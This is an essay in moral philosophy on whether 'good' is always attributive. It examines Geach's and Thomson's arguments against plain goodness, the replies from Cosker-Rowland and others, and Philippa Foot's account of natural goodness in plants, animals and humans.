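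His distinction between nouns is a more serious problem for Geach's ethics. Geach said that if we don't know what hygrometers are for, we don't really know what "hygrometer" means. But we can know what human beings are without knowing what they are for. Geach admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man", and although he thought it possible, he didn't do it in this paper. He argued only that nobody can avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad is relevant to everyone's choices, whereas calling a tennis stroke good matters only to people who want to play well. Even if this is true, it doesn't tell us which ways of acting are good.

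Pigden imagines that Cecil Rhodes calls a Captain Jamieson a good man because of his ruthless zeal for the British Empire. An opponent of the Empire will disagree, but both know what a man is, and a dictionary can't settle their dispute. Knowles suggests that Geach could define a good man as one who conducts his affairs morally, which would make "man" a functional word. But Rhodes and his opponent disagree about what morality requires, so this only moves the dispute to another word. If God made human beings for a purpose, as Geach believed, that purpose might settle it, but we couldn't discover the purpose just by understanding the words "human being".

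This objection doesn't affect Geach's claim about grammar. "Good" may always need a noun even if some nouns, including "pebble" and perhaps "human being", don't set a standard by themselves.

### A being that belongs to no kind

Many theologians hold that God belongs to no kind. In *The Problem of Evil and the Grammar of Goodness*, Wiland (2018) uses Geach's thesis to attack two arguments about God. One concludes that there is no good God because there is avoidable suffering. The other tries to prove that God exists from the idea of a being so great that we can't conceive of a greater one. Both assume that we can sensibly call God good or great. If "good" means good as a member of some kind, and God belongs to no kind, that assumption is false and both arguments fail.

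Believers may be glad to lose the first argument, but they would also have to stop saying that God is good. Wiland thinks they could still say that God has no defects. Peters points out that "defective" may be attributive too, in which case "God has no defects" makes no more sense than "God is good".

Peters's own solution is that Geach requires only a noun, which need not name a kind. "God" is a noun, so "God is good" can mean that God is good in the way proper to God. Peters explains this using Thomas Aquinas, who held that existence and goodness are the same in reality and differ only in how we think of them. Socrates exists as a human being, so he is good as a human being. God's existence is not limited to any kind, so God's goodness isn't either.

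Peters is right that Geach says "good" needs a noun and hardly mentions kinds. But "event" is a noun too, and Geach rejects it because it sets no standard. So Peters has to say what standard the noun "God" sets. A follower of Aquinas can answer that God is good without limit, and not as one sort of thing among others. But goodness of this sort is hard to distinguish from plain goodness, which Geach said made no sense.

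## Is anything good without being good of a kind or good for someone?

Geach's rule that "good" always needs a noun is too strict for much ordinary English. A nurse may be good with children, a textbook may be good to use in teaching logic, and fish may be good for cats. In each case we specify how something is good without calling it a good example of anything. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson therefore proposed a looser rule, that whatever is good is good in some respect. Being good of a kind and being good for someone are two such respects. She developed this view in a 1997 article, "The Right and the Good", in *Goodness and Advice*, which began as lectures at Princeton in 1999, and in *Normativity* (2008). If she is right, one thing can be better than another in some respect, but nothing is simply better than anything else.

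### Umbrellas and pebbles

Thomson took Moore to believe that all good things share one property. On that view, a good tennis player is someone who is good and plays tennis. Her test, set out in detail in *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein 2014), considers things that belong to two kinds. If a red car is also a birthday present, it is a red birthday present. But a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a terrible chess player. If one property made her good, and not merely good at tennis, she would be a good chess player too. Thomson concluded that there is no such property.

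This test avoids a difficulty in Geach's version, where "this is a car and it is good" sounds like a fair translation of "this is a good car". Nobody thinks that skill at tennis guarantees skill at chess. But the test still concerns phrases where "good" comes before a noun, and Moore was interested in sentences like "pleasure is good".

Thomson paraphrased those sentences. "Pleasure is good" might be short for "pleasure is good for you", and "beauty is good" might mean that beauty is good to look at. In *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good* she also describes "activity goodness", which people have when they are good at an activity such as dancing or carpentry. Her paraphrases are plausible, but Almotahari and Hosein point out that she has to find a new one for each new example an opponent thinks of, and the opponent can always say that it leaves something out.

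Some kinds determine by themselves the respect in which their members can be good, and Thomson calls these goodness-fixing kinds. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, quote her definition, on which a kind K is goodness-fixing if being a K "itself sets the standards that a K has to meet" to be good as a K. One of her examples is the umbrella. We can hardly learn what an umbrella is without learning that it should keep off the rain, so anyone who knows what umbrellas are knows roughly what a good one is like.

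A pancreas also passes this test, because part of its function is to make insulin, and one that makes none is a bad pancreas. A seeing-eye dog that leads its owner into traffic is a bad seeing-eye dog, however healthy and affectionate it is. Pebbles fail the test because, as Raz noticed, nothing about being a pebble determines what would make one good.

But a pebble can be good in other respects. A large one may make a good seat, just as a frying pan may be good at toasting bread compared with other frying pans. In such cases we judge a member of one kind by the standards of another. The theory allows this for any two kinds, so we could judge a trout as an umbrella and find it a bad one.

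According to Thomson, these standards don't depend on what anyone happens to want. A toaster that always burns the bread is a bad toaster, even if its owner likes burnt toast. But she never gave a general account of what makes a kind goodness-fixing. She mentions functions, the intentions of designers, and capacities, and in 2011 she wrote that a full explanation would be very welcome. Without one, we can sort the easy cases by asking whether something could be bad just as a member of its kind, but people who disagree about a kind will also disagree about the answer.

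### The best outcome

Thomson thought her conclusion ruined consequentialism, the view that we ought always to act so as to bring about the best results. Tucker's *Simply Good* quotes her summary of Moore's version. On this version, some things are good, so there is a property of goodness, and therefore also a relation of being better. Alfred ought to do whatever will make the world better than his other options would. Thomson argued that if nothing is simply good, we have no reason to believe in a relation of being simply better, and Moore's account of what Alfred ought to do has no basis.

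In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson argues that an act can be good only in one way or another, for example good for Smith. She holds that we ought above all to avoid injustice, and that whether an act is unjust depends on the rights of the people it affects and on how good or bad it is for them.

A consequentialist might try to satisfy Thomson by supplying a noun, saying that we should bring about a good outcome, or a good possible world, meaning a complete way that things might be. Almotahari and Hosein don't think "possible world" sets a standard as "umbrella" does, and they compare it with "object". If the Prophet's sword is famous, then it is a famous object, but it isn't famous *as* an object, and no object is more famous as an object than any other. They find it just as hard to say what would make a world good as a possible world. Tucker, who defends Moore, agrees with Thomson that states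 of affairs, outcomes and worlds don't set their own standards.

The consequentialist could instead say that we should do what is best for people. Almotahari and Hosein allow, for the sake of argument, that we can add up benefits and losses to different people, but they deny that the total determines what we ought to do. Suppose you are in a boat with four starving people who will survive only if you offer yourself as food. Doing so may be better for the group, but it isn't odd to say that you don't have to, or that you mustn't kill a sixth person to feed them.

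Some consequentialists would say that you do have to offer yourself, so the example won't persuade them. Almotahari and Hosein also concede that someone could tell us to produce as much pleasure as possible without mentioning goodness. Thomson's argument therefore doesn't refute every consequentialist theory, but it removes a thought that makes such theories hard to resist, namely that it can't be right to choose a worse outcome when a better one is available.

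Philippa Foot had attacked that thought in 1985, in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues". She asked why those of us who reject utilitarianism still feel that "it must be right, although we insist that it is wrong". She answered that we too readily assume we know what a better state of affairs is. When a general calls the fall of a city a good thing, he usually means that it is good for his side. If he says he means that it is simply good, and not good for anyone or from anyone's point of view, it isn't clear what he is claiming.

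Foot did allow moral people to speak of good outcomes. Benevolence is a virtue, and a benevolent person aims at the good of others, so she will call it a good thing when a famine ends. But this use of the phrase belongs within morality, where justice also limits what we may do. If we could end the famine only by murdering someone, justice would forbid it. In Foot's view, we can't then appeal to a better outcome, judged from outside morality, to decide whether justice is worth respecting.

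This argument doesn't depend on the grammar of adjectives, so it avoids the objections that Pigden and others raised against Geach. An opponent could reply that if a man dies in an accident and his organs save five people, benevolent onlookers will think this less terrible than five deaths. If someone murders him for his organs, the same man dies and the same five people live. It seems strange that we can compare the numbers of deaths after the accident but not after the murder. Foot could say that the murder is part of what happened, so the outcomes differ. That is true, but the opponent may then ask how bad the murder makes the outcome, and whether saving ten lives would make up for it.

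### Counting the same pain twice

The Aristotle scholar Richard Kraut accepts in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) that talk of plain goodness is meaningful, but he thinks that nothing has the property, because we can explain all our reasons without it.

Suppose you are wondering whether to give up smoking. If you go on, you will probably suffer, and that is bad for you. If your suffering were also simply bad, you would seem to have a second reason to stop, but Kraut objects that this would count the same pain twice. Once we know for whom something is good or bad, he argues, plain goodness and badness add nothing. As Babbitt (2018) summarises the rest of the argument in *Simple Goodness and Ethical Theory*, if plain goodness never gives us a reason to do anything, it is irrelevant to our decisions, and we can drop it without loss.

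Cosker-Rowland (2015), whose analysis of goodness in terms of reasons is one of the attempts to find a common element in all good things, replies to this argument in *In defence of good simpliciter*. If a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, we don't have three reasons to take it, because "best" only sums up the other two. In the same way, the pleasure of a holiday is a reason to go, but it isn't a further reason that the holiday would be good for you, or that it would be good. So if double counting were enough to get rid of plain goodness, it would get rid of goodness for someone as well.

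Hurka (2020) argues in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* that any useful notion of "good for" is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good". When a pleasure is good for someone and also, supposedly, simply good, we can't tell from the overlap which description to keep.

To decide between them, we need cases in which something seems worth having although it benefits nobody. Cosker-Rowland imagines that a rainforest's survival would be good for only one person, who is evil. We would still have reason to hope that it survives. But Kraut could say that its survival is good for the monkeys and frogs that live there. A harder case for him is a useless mathematical discovery that makes life slightly worse for the people who discover it. Cosker-Rowland thinks that, if mathematical discoveries are good in themselves, we should still hope that they make it. Kraut might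 say that we hope for it because we are interested in mathematics, and the discovery would satisfy that interest. That would explain why mathematicians hope for the discovery, but it would not explain as well why someone who will never hear of it still thinks it worth making.

### An aircraft that used to be good

Klenk and van de Poel argue that Thomson's account of goodness within a kind can't properly explain how people disagree about whether something is good of its kind, or how the standards for this change. Their example is the Junkers G.38, which carried up to 34 passengers in luxury and was an excellent civil aircraft in the 1930s. It was also deafening, and nobody would call it a good civil aircraft now.

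Suppose two well-informed people disagree about whether the G.38 is a good aircraft. Thomson says that we learn what makes a good umbrella in learning what an umbrella is, and presumably the same goes for aircraft. If both people know what an aircraft is, they know the standards, and if they also know all about the G.38, they know whether it meets them. It seems they can disagree only by judging the plane in different respects. One may be judging it as an aircraft and the other as an aircraft for its time, in which case they are talking past each other.

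This objection depends on taking Thomson's remark about learning very strictly. She admits that it may be hard to state exactly what makes a good umbrella. People who know what a novel is can argue for years about what makes a good one, and their disagreement is real. She can allow for this if knowing a kind gives us only a rough grasp of its standards. Klenk and van de Poel accept that a theory of this type could give up the strict claim.

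Giving up the idea that knowing a kind tells us what its good members are like has more serious consequences when the kind is "human being". Cosker-Rowland reports Thomson's view that human beings, unlike other animals, can act morally well, and that a good human being is one who does. Klenk and van de Poel cite Hare's story of a missionary among cannibals, who use "good" to praise people he considers brutal. Both sides know what human beings are, so if they really disagree, knowing the kind can leave us ignorant of what its good members are like, even on the most important points.

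The objection about change is less serious. Klenk and van de Poel suggest that low emissions are now one of the standards for a good aircraft, though they weren't in the 1930s. If the kind itself sets the standards, it is hard to see how they could change while the kind stays the same. But Thomson could deny that the standards have changed. An aircraft that carries people quickly, safely and quietly while damaging the climate may be a good aircraft that is bad for us. She could also say that the G.38 was good for an aircraft of the 1930s, because what we can expect of an aircraft depends on what else people know how to build.

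Klenk and van de Poel consider a version of this reply in which a narrower kind, such as "aircraft from the 1930s", sets how well a plane must do to count as good. They object that two kinds would then determine its goodness instead of one. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, since we can call a player good for a beginner without supposing that beginners play a different game.

### Torquemada at the chessboard

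The most common objection to Thomson, which Pigden made to Geach, is that "good" may also have a plain use, in which something is simply good. "Famous" seems to have both uses. Muhammad Ali was simply famous, while a famous stamp collector may be famous only among stamp collectors.

Thomson accepted this about "famous" but argued that "good" was different. She said we know that being simply famous is being well known, but she could find no comparable account of being simply good. Tucker objects that this reverses her argument. Thomson had inferred from the way we use the word "good" that there is no property of being simply good, and now she infers that we can't use the word that way because there is no such property. Almotahari and Hosein add that Moore never promised a definition, and that nobody has a good definition of truth or existence either.

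Another common objection is that even if the English word "good" doesn't stand for plain goodness, a philosopher could invent a word, "good*", that does. Richard Arneson compares this to Einstein's need for new concepts in physics.

Almotahari and Hosein agree that Thomson's argument fails as it stands, and try to repair it. They begin by supposing that there is a property of being simply good.

1. If there is such a property, we can think about it.
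2. If we can think about it, we can use "good" to express it in a sentence such as "pleasure is good".
3. If we can do that, we can also use "good" to express it before a noun, as in "pleasure is a good sensation".
4. But we can't use "good" to express it before a noun.
5. So there is no such property.

"Famous" again helps to explain the step from "pleasure is good" to "pleasure is a good sensation". Suppose the tennis champion Roger Federer also plays a little chess. We can call him a famous chess player and then add that chess isn't what made him famous. This is misleading, but it makes sense. It means that he is famous and plays chess, so "famous" can keep its plain meaning even before a noun.

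Calling someone a good chess player apparently can't mean that he is simply good and plays chess. Suppose that Tomás de Torquemada, who ran the Spanish Inquisition, was good at torturing people and also played chess. Almotahari and Hosein consider the claim that he was a good chess player but wasn't good as a chess player. They and the people they consulted found this contradictory. They admit that if we were discussing whether any tennis players are honest, "Federer is a good tennis player" could mean that he is a decent man who plays tennis. But decency is a particular way of being good, and it isn't the way a sensation or an outcome is supposed to be good.

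The argument also counts against the proposal to invent a word for plain goodness. Plain goodness is supposed to be present in pleasure, love and knowledge and to guide our everyday decisions, so it would be very strange if English had no way of mentioning it. Nobody had a word for the Higgs boson before particle physics, but the Higgs boson is hard to detect and plays no part in ordinary decisions.

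Byrne (2016), in *Might anything be plain good?*, points out that most of this depends on the premise that an adjective has a plain use only if it can keep that use before a noun. The word "sorry" gives us reason to doubt this. A surgeon who is sorry regrets something, but a sorry surgeon is a pathetic one. The word loses its first meaning when it comes before a noun, yet nobody would infer that there is no such thing as regret. Almotahari and Hosein might reply that "sorry" is a quirk of English, but they would then have to show that "good" isn't a similar quirk.

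They have also given their opponents a way to resist the claim that "good" never has its plain meaning before a noun. In their view, "famous object" means something that is simply famous, because "object" is too empty to change the sense of "famous". So the natural place to look for plain goodness would be phrases like "good state of affairs", where the noun is just as empty. They reply that having a headache is a good excuse to leave a party, but it doesn't follow that it is a good state of affairs. This is true, but only because a good excuse is good as an excuse. A follower of Moore can say that "excuse" and "torturer" come with standards that "good" has to follow, while "state of affairs" comes with none.

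Almotahari and Hosein think that if "good" had a plain meaning, that meaning should be available with any noun. This is reasonable, since "famous" keeps its plain meaning even before "chess player". But not every adjective has to work this way, so their argument is evidence against plain goodness rather than proof.

They conclude that Thomson seems to have been right all along. They admit that they can't fully explain what people mean by saying that falling in love for the first time was good. Perhaps the context supplies a respect in which it was good, or perhaps the speaker is only recommending the experience. They also observe that in conversation we interpret people so generously that we think we understand "More people have read books by Marquez than I have", and notice only afterwards that the sentence has no meaning.

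### The case for plain goodness

Cosker-Rowland begins with debates that seem to be about plain goodness. Some people think that democracy is valuable only for its benefits, while others think that it would have value even without them. Some believe that punishing a murderer is good even if it deters and reforms nobody. If talk of plain goodness is meaningless, one side in each debate is talking nonsense, and if there is no such property as plain goodness, that side is wrong whatever its arguments. Cosker-Rowland argues that we shouldn't accept either result without a good reason.

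In everyday speech, too, when people say it is good that the Nazis lost the war, they seem to mean more than that it was good for many people. Such remarks may be rare, but Cosker-Rowland's explanation is that we seldom tell people what they already know. For example, it would be wrong to kill a child in a playground, but it would be odd to point at her and say so.

These examples count somewhat against Thomson's view, but less than Cosker-Rowland suggests. Someone who favours punishing murderers can say that they deserve it, or that justice requires it, without mentioning goodness. A defender of democracy can say that citizens have a right to a vote whether or not it benefits them. Both would still disagree with people who care only about benefits. The remark about the Nazis is harder to rephrase this way, because it isn't about what anyone deserves or has a right to. It may mean that everyone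 has reason to be glad that the Nazis lost.

That translation would suit Cosker-Rowland, who takes "pleasure is good" to mean that pleasure is desirable for its own sake. If something is simply good, everyone has reason to respond to it favourably. If it is good for Sue, at least those who care about Sue have such reasons, and if it is a good knife, people who want a knife or have reason to want one have them. Even a good doomsday device gives reasons, though perhaps only to a merely possible person who has a use for it.

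This answers two of Thomson's complaints. She thought that a plain sense would make "good" ambiguous, but its senses would have much more in common than the two senses of "bank". She also thought that nobody could say what being simply good is, but this is a fairly clear proposal. We can still dispute whether there are reasons to want something that don't come from its kind or from anyone's benefit. That question is about reasons, and testing sentences about tennis players won't answer it.

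Thomson also objected that we know how to find out whether a toaster is good but not whether something is simply good. Cosker-Rowland replies that people disagree just as much about what makes a good person or a good film. The reply is convincing, and it is a particular problem for Thomson if, as the story of the missionary suggests, understanding "human being" doesn't tell us which human beings are good.

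Foot suspected that plain goodness would have to be goodness from the point of view of the universe, with no connection to living beings. Cosker-Rowland distinguishes the features that make something good from what explains why they make it good. Someone could hold that pleasure is simply good, and that the explanation is that we would all judge it good if we were perfectly rational. Plain goodness would then depend on human judgement without being the same as goodness for human beings. This makes it less mysterious, though Foot could ask what these perfectly rational people would be judging when they called pleasure good.

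Tucker argues that Thomson misread Moore. Thomson says that Moore's property belongs to everything that is good in any way, which Tucker calls generic goodness. Nothing could lack this property. If something were good in no way, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, and so it would be good in a way after all. By similar reasoning, everything is also generically bad. Nobody could aim to produce as much as possible of a property that everything already has.

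Moore wrote in a later preface to *Principia Ethica* that the "good" he cared about was only one of the word's meanings. He meant intrinsic goodness, which depends only on the nature of the thing that has it. Tucker is willing to give up generic goodness entirely, because Moore's theory of right action doesn't need it.

This corrects Thomson's history but doesn't end the dispute. Tucker admits that intrinsic goodness is neither goodness of a kind nor goodness for someone, so it is a sort of plain goodness, and we can still ask what it is. Tucker replies that every theory has some undefined notions, and that we should judge them by how useful they are to the theory. Moore doesn't define intrinsic goodness, but he says that it depends on a thing's own nature, belongs to the thing necessarily, and would remain even if nothing else existed.

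These conditions don't identify what Moore is talking about, because the number of people involved in a state of affairs might also meet them. Intrinsic goodness differs from such a number in its connection with action, since Moore holds that right actions are those with the intrinsically best results. But Foot and Thomson reject that connection, so they can fairly say that the notion hasn't yet served any purpose of theirs.

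### English, concepts and properties

The sceptics' claims vary widely in strength. The most modest is that when "good" comes before an English noun like "toaster" or "tennis player", the noun sets the standard. Nobody in this debate has refuted that, and even Thomson's critics mostly accept it. The stronger claim that English speakers never call anything simply good is doubtful, because the remark about the Nazis and others like it are hard to paraphrase.

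It is harder still to believe that we have no concept of plain goodness. Kraut seems to understand what he denies, and Moore's other critics seemed to understand it too when they argued about whether only pleasure was plainly good. People can wrongly think they understand something, as the sentence about Marquez shows. But we can see that the sentence makes no sense as soon as we look at it closely, whereas philosophers have examined plain goodness for more than a century and still disagree about whether it makes sense.

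Grammar alone is not enough to support claims about which properties exist. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) makes this point with a parallel argument about obligation. If Thomson can infer that there is no plain goodness because all goodness is goodness in a way, someone else can similarly infer that there is no plain obligation. Thomson can't welcome this conclusion, because she thinks we ought to avoid injustice, and she presumably doesn't mean only that the rules of some practice forbid it. It seems right to conclude, as the article does, that the meanings of words neither rule out nor guarantee plain goodness and plain obligation.

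The case against the property therefore has to rest on arguments like Kraut's, that we never need it to explain our reasons. *Who needs 'just plain' goodness*, another reply to Almotahari and Hosein, maintains that the property is central to moral theory. Babbitt finds that none of the arguments by Geach, Thomson and Kraut forces us to eliminate plain goodness. She objects instead that appeals to it let people with social power present their intuitions as insights into what is good. That is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to see what is simply good, but the property could exist even if people often misused the idea.

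The modest claim about English is the easiest to defend, and it limits how we can compare different kinds of things. Someone who says that human beings are better than trout can't explain what she means by pointing to good human beings and good trout, because "good" has a different standard in each phrase. Her claim may still be meaningful, and even true, but she will have to say what reasons we have to value human beings more highly, and those reasons can't just be that we do well by human standards.

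## Can human goodness be judged as we judge plants and animals? Foot's account

Geach thought we could get from "human being" to "good human being", but he didn't show how. Philippa Foot tried to show how in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She accepted his view that "good" needs a noun, and argued that when the noun names a living thing, the standard comes from how that kind of thing lives. We already judge roots and eyes by such standards, and she thought we judge a person's honesty in the same way. Lott (2018) explains in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot first planned to name the book after the "grammar" of goodness, meaning the logical connections among judgements of this sort.

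### Finding fault with a deer

Foot's method begins with statements like "rabbits are herbivores" and "cats have four legs", which her student Michael Thompson had studied and called natural-historical judgements. These statements describe a species' life form, meaning its characteristic way of living, so "cats have four legs" doesn't mean that all or even most cats have four. Lott imagines a disease that destroys the legs of all living Asian elephants. It would still be true that the Asian elephant has four legs. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, repeats Thompson's example of a jellyfish with 140 tentacles. That description can be true even though the average number among living specimens may never have been exactly 140, and far more eggs die than grow into adults.

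Thompson thinks we need some grasp of a life form even to recognise that a thing is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philippa Foot* (2018, revised 2026) illustrates this with eating. An animal that swallows something is eating only if that sort of stuff normally nourishes animals of its kind; otherwise it is a lucky accident. Similarly, we have to know something about ferns to tell a fern's own growth from a growth caused by blight, whereas a rubbish heap can grow but has no right or wrong way to do so.

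Only some statements about a life form give us a standard for judging its members. Blue tits have a round blue patch on the head, but Foot thought the patch played no part in the bird's life, so a tit without one has nothing wrong with it. A peacock's tail attracts females, so a drab tail is a defect. Millum makes the same point about hearts, which pump blood and also make a noise. A silent heart that pumped properly would be a good heart. For plants and animals, Foot counts only features that help with development, self-maintenance or reproduction.

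*Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* (Levy, 2009) sets out the remaining steps. Applied to Foot's example of the deer, the whole method is as follows.

1. Deer run swiftly.
2. Running swiftly helps deer to survive, because they escape from predators by flight.
3. So a deer ought to be swift.
4. This deer is slow, so it is defective in that respect.

The "ought" in the third step is the one we use when we say that a baby ought to have some teeth by now, rather than an order to the deer.

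The verdict doesn't depend on luck or on the individual's own advantage. Foot imagines a hunter's trap that catches the swiftest deer because it is ahead of the others. The slow deer survives by luck, but it is still a defective deer. A wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf, although it may never go hungry.

### Keeping a promise

Foot judges the human will in the same way as she judges plants and animals. She agrees with Geach that human beings need virtues as bees need stings. One of her examples is promise keeping, which we can work through in the same steps as the deer example.

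People live by relying on one another. They lend tools, look after each other's children and work now for payment later, often when nobody could force the other person to do his part. They manage this largely by giving their word, so treating a promise as a reason for action helps human beings to live as they do. Suppose a man borrows money, promises to return it, and sees no reason to do so once the lender has moved away. His will is defective, as the slow deer's legs are, even though he may benefit from the defect as the idle wolf does.

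Foot calls the difference between the man and the wolf a "sea change". Animals go after the good things they see, whereas human beings go after what they see *as* good. We can ask why we should keep a promise, and Foot thinks the answer isn't hard to find, since everybody knows enough to ask how we could get on without justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this difference is also why we blame the borrower but not someone who is short-sighted. The borrower's defect lies in how he responds to reasons, and we hold him responsible for that.

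Foot thinks that someone may break a trivial promise if she unexpectedly gets the chance to do what she has wanted to do all her life. She also thinks that a good human life involves more than surviving and having children. She counts being unable to have children as a defect, but thinks that choosing not to have them needn't be one. In "Rationality and Goodness" (2004) she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS, and whom the Nazis condemned to death. She thinks that he chose rationally, and that we should give up any theory of rationality that implies otherwise.

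These claims about human beings are sensible, but they make Foot's second step much harder. We can find out whether speed helps deer survive, but if the human good isn't survival, we need some idea of what a good human life is before we can say which qualities it requires. Foot thinks we already have such an idea, and most of her critics ask where it comes from.

### A goodness that depends on nothing else

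Foot calls natural goodness "autonomous" because it depends directly on how an individual is related to its own life form, not on what other beings want from it. An oak's strong roots would be good roots even if nobody had any use for oaks. As Hlobil and Nieswandt point out in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, she also recognises a "secondary" goodness, which a horse has when it carries us as we want it to.

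Each species therefore has its own standard. A mole rat that sees as badly as mole rats normally do has nothing wrong with its eyes, but a hawk with the same eyesight would starve. Hawks see better than mole rats, but we can't conclude by Foot's method that the hawk is the better animal, because the method takes a life form for granted and measures individuals against it. This doesn't prove that species can't be ranked, but it gives us no standard for ranking them, since Foot has no equivalent of the divine being that Aristotle thought other creatures resembled more or less closely.

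We might still wonder whether a whole species could live badly. Lott discusses bull elk, which fight over females every autumn and sometimes kill each other, though we can easily imagine a safer way for elk to breed. He replies that a wound counts as an injury to an elk only because it stops the elk from living as elk do, so we still rely on the elk's own standard when we say that breeding differently would be better for them. He seems to be right, but this also means that one part of a species' way of life can interfere with the rest, so elk might live less well than they could by their own standard. We still couldn't tell from this whether elk rank below some more peaceful animal.

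Lott uses the same idea to connect being a good deer with what is good for the deer. He argues that the trap is bad for the trapped deer because it can no longer run or feed, and that its swiftness did it no harm, though it may seem to have. On his reading of Foot, something is good for a living thing if it supports the activities characteristic of its kind, and a good specimen is fit for those activities. Zoo wolves benefit from meat they haven't hunted, but only because it keeps them able to do what wolves do. They would be better off still if they could hunt.

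If this is correct, it partly answers Glassen's complaint that being a good human being may not be good for you. The male spider that dies after mating is still a difficult case. Lott could say that mating is good for him and only the dying is bad, as he says about elk and their wounds. But if being eaten by the female is part of how the species reproduces, we can't separate the mating from the death so easily.

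### Lions, gangsters and genes

Some critics object that Foot's picture of living things is out of date. She treats organisms and fairly stable species as basic, whereas evolutionary biology explains much of what animals do by the spread of genes through changing populations. The two approaches can assign different functions to the same behavior. For example, when a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the previous male's cubs, which makes the females ready to breed with him sooner. A biologist can explain this as a way of spreading his genes, but it is much harder to see how it benefits the pride.

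Foot's defenders reply that she never meant to derive ethics from biology. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, she and Thompson use "species" in its everyday sense, not as evolutionary theorists do. Others add that biologists have to recognise that animals eat, grow and breed before they can explain how these activities evolved, so biology relies on life forms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "function" can only mean what natural selection favoured. A doctor can know what kidneys do for us without knowing how they evolved. But it doesn't help much with the lions, because killing cubs seems to be part of how lions live even if we use "species" in its everyday sense.

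Levy argues that the same problem arises for human beings. He begins with Geach's bees. Only the workers sting, and drones have no sting, so "honeybees sting" isn't a standard for every honeybee. Perhaps human virtues are divided up too. A town with soldiers and police can manage well if its clerks are timid. A union negotiator who honestly reveals the lowest offer her members would accept has let them down. Levy's next example is coyotes, which had to change their habits in Yellowstone when wolves returned, while in Los Angeles they live on what people throw away. These are different ways of surviving, and it would be arbitrary to call any of these coyotes defective.

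Organised crime is also a way of making a living. Gangs take a share of what other people produce and keep rival gangs out, and some kill the children of the men they replace. If "humans prey upon each other" is a true statement about how human beings live, a successful gangster seems to be a good human being. We might object that everyone else would be better off without gangs. Levy answers that lions would be better off if males didn't kill cubs, yet Foot has to accept this killing as part of what makes a good male lion.

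The negotiator is the weakest of these examples, because both sides expect her to conceal her position and she can do so without lying. The gangster is a harder case. Foot would say that the gangster, unlike the lion, can understand that other people's suffering is a reason not to hurt them, and that he reasons badly if he ignores it. Most of us would agree. But we are now judging him by a standard of good reasoning, and Levy will ask what makes that the human standard, since gangsters are human too and reason differently.

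Jordan discusses a dilemma that Woodcock posed for Foot, that her account either has morally objectionable results or appeals to a standard that doesn't come from natural norms. Jordan accepts that Foot needs a standard that doesn't come from what is typical of human beings, but argues that this would be a fault only if Foot were trying to establish a particular view of what human goodness consists in, which Jordan thinks she wasn't. Thompson makes a related argument in *Apprehending Human Form* (2010) against an exaggerated empiricism about our knowledge of the human life form. He holds that we don't have to learn how human beings live by observing them from a distance.

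Jordan's answer protects Foot's account but makes it less useful in an argument. If our description of human life relies on our moral views, we can't use it to prove those views to a gangster who doesn't share them. Pigden's example of Cecil Rhodes and Captain Jamieson is as awkward for Foot as it was for Geach.

### Why care about being a good human being?

David Copp and David Sobel raised a different objection, asking why anyone should especially care about being a good human being, even if we knew what one was. We don't always want things to meet the standards of their kind. In an example from Hlobil and Nieswandt, someone says that all the land mines in a batch are defective, and that this is how they should be. Most of us similarly don't want mosquitoes to be good specimens of their kind.

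Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that the critics have misread Foot. The critics take her to believe that everything has to be evaluated as the kind of thing it is, that we therefore ought to be good human beings, and that we ought to aim at whatever promotes the human way of life. Hlobil and Nieswandt think she is committed to none of these claims. She can't hold the first, because she says that a horse may be good in the secondary sense, by a standard that comes from its rider.

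Foot allows us to judge a creature by a standard from outside its life form, so readers are wrong to cite her, as they often do, for the claim that things can be good only as members of their kind. Such judgments still rely on a standard of the sort Geach and Thomson required, so they don't restore plain goodness. When we call the horse good as a mount, or good for carrying people, we have said how it is good.

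Their reply to the other two claims depends on separating a reason for doing something from the explanation of why it is a reason. If a friend helped you get a job, that is your reason to thank her. If a philosopher asks why being helped is a reason for gratitude, Foot's answer will refer to what people need to live together well. But you thank your friend because she helped you, not to promote the human way of life or to be a fine specimen of humanity. Similarly, we can make a valid inference without being able to prove that it is valid.

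So Foot never tells anyone to keep a promise *because* good human beings do. If Copp and Sobel want her to supply a motive, she can reply that she never aimed to, and that no theory will make everyone act on good reasons. They could still ask why facts about human life should decide what counts as a good reason.

### The wolf that asks why

The philosopher John McDowell raises this question with a story about a wolf, which *Moral Natural Norms* (Deligiorgi, 2019) retells. Suppose some wolves acquire reason. One of them, now able to consider alternatives, realizes that he could idle through the hunt and still take his share of the prey, so he asks why he should help. We can truthfully tell him that wolves need to cooperate to hunt successfully, but he can still ask why that gives him a reason to do his part.

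An ordinary wolf never faces this question. But a wolf who can step back from his impulses can treat what wolves need as one more fact to consider, and he may decide that it doesn't settle what *he* should do. McDowell isn't recommending idleness. He thinks a good upbringing teaches us to recognize reasons that we couldn't have found in a natural history of our species.

Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that the wolf may be asking either of two questions. If he wants a further reason for hunting, no answer will satisfy him, because he can always ask for another. If he wants to know why the needs of the pack are a reason for him to hunt, a theory can explain this by describing how wolves live. The explanation has to be true, but it doesn't have to motivate him.

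This seems right about the first question, because reasons have to stop somewhere. On the second, the wolf may suspect that good reasoning has its own standards, which don't come from the life of wolves or any other animal. Hlobil and Nieswandt admit the argument reaches a stalemate here. Their opponent thinks such standards exist, and Foot denies it.

### Human being or rational being?

The dispute is now about which kind we should judge a reasoning creature by. *Philippa Foot a snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, observes that perhaps everyone agrees that human nature matters to morality in one way, since there would be no moral questions if we couldn't make moral choices. It is less clear whether anything more specific about human beings matters.

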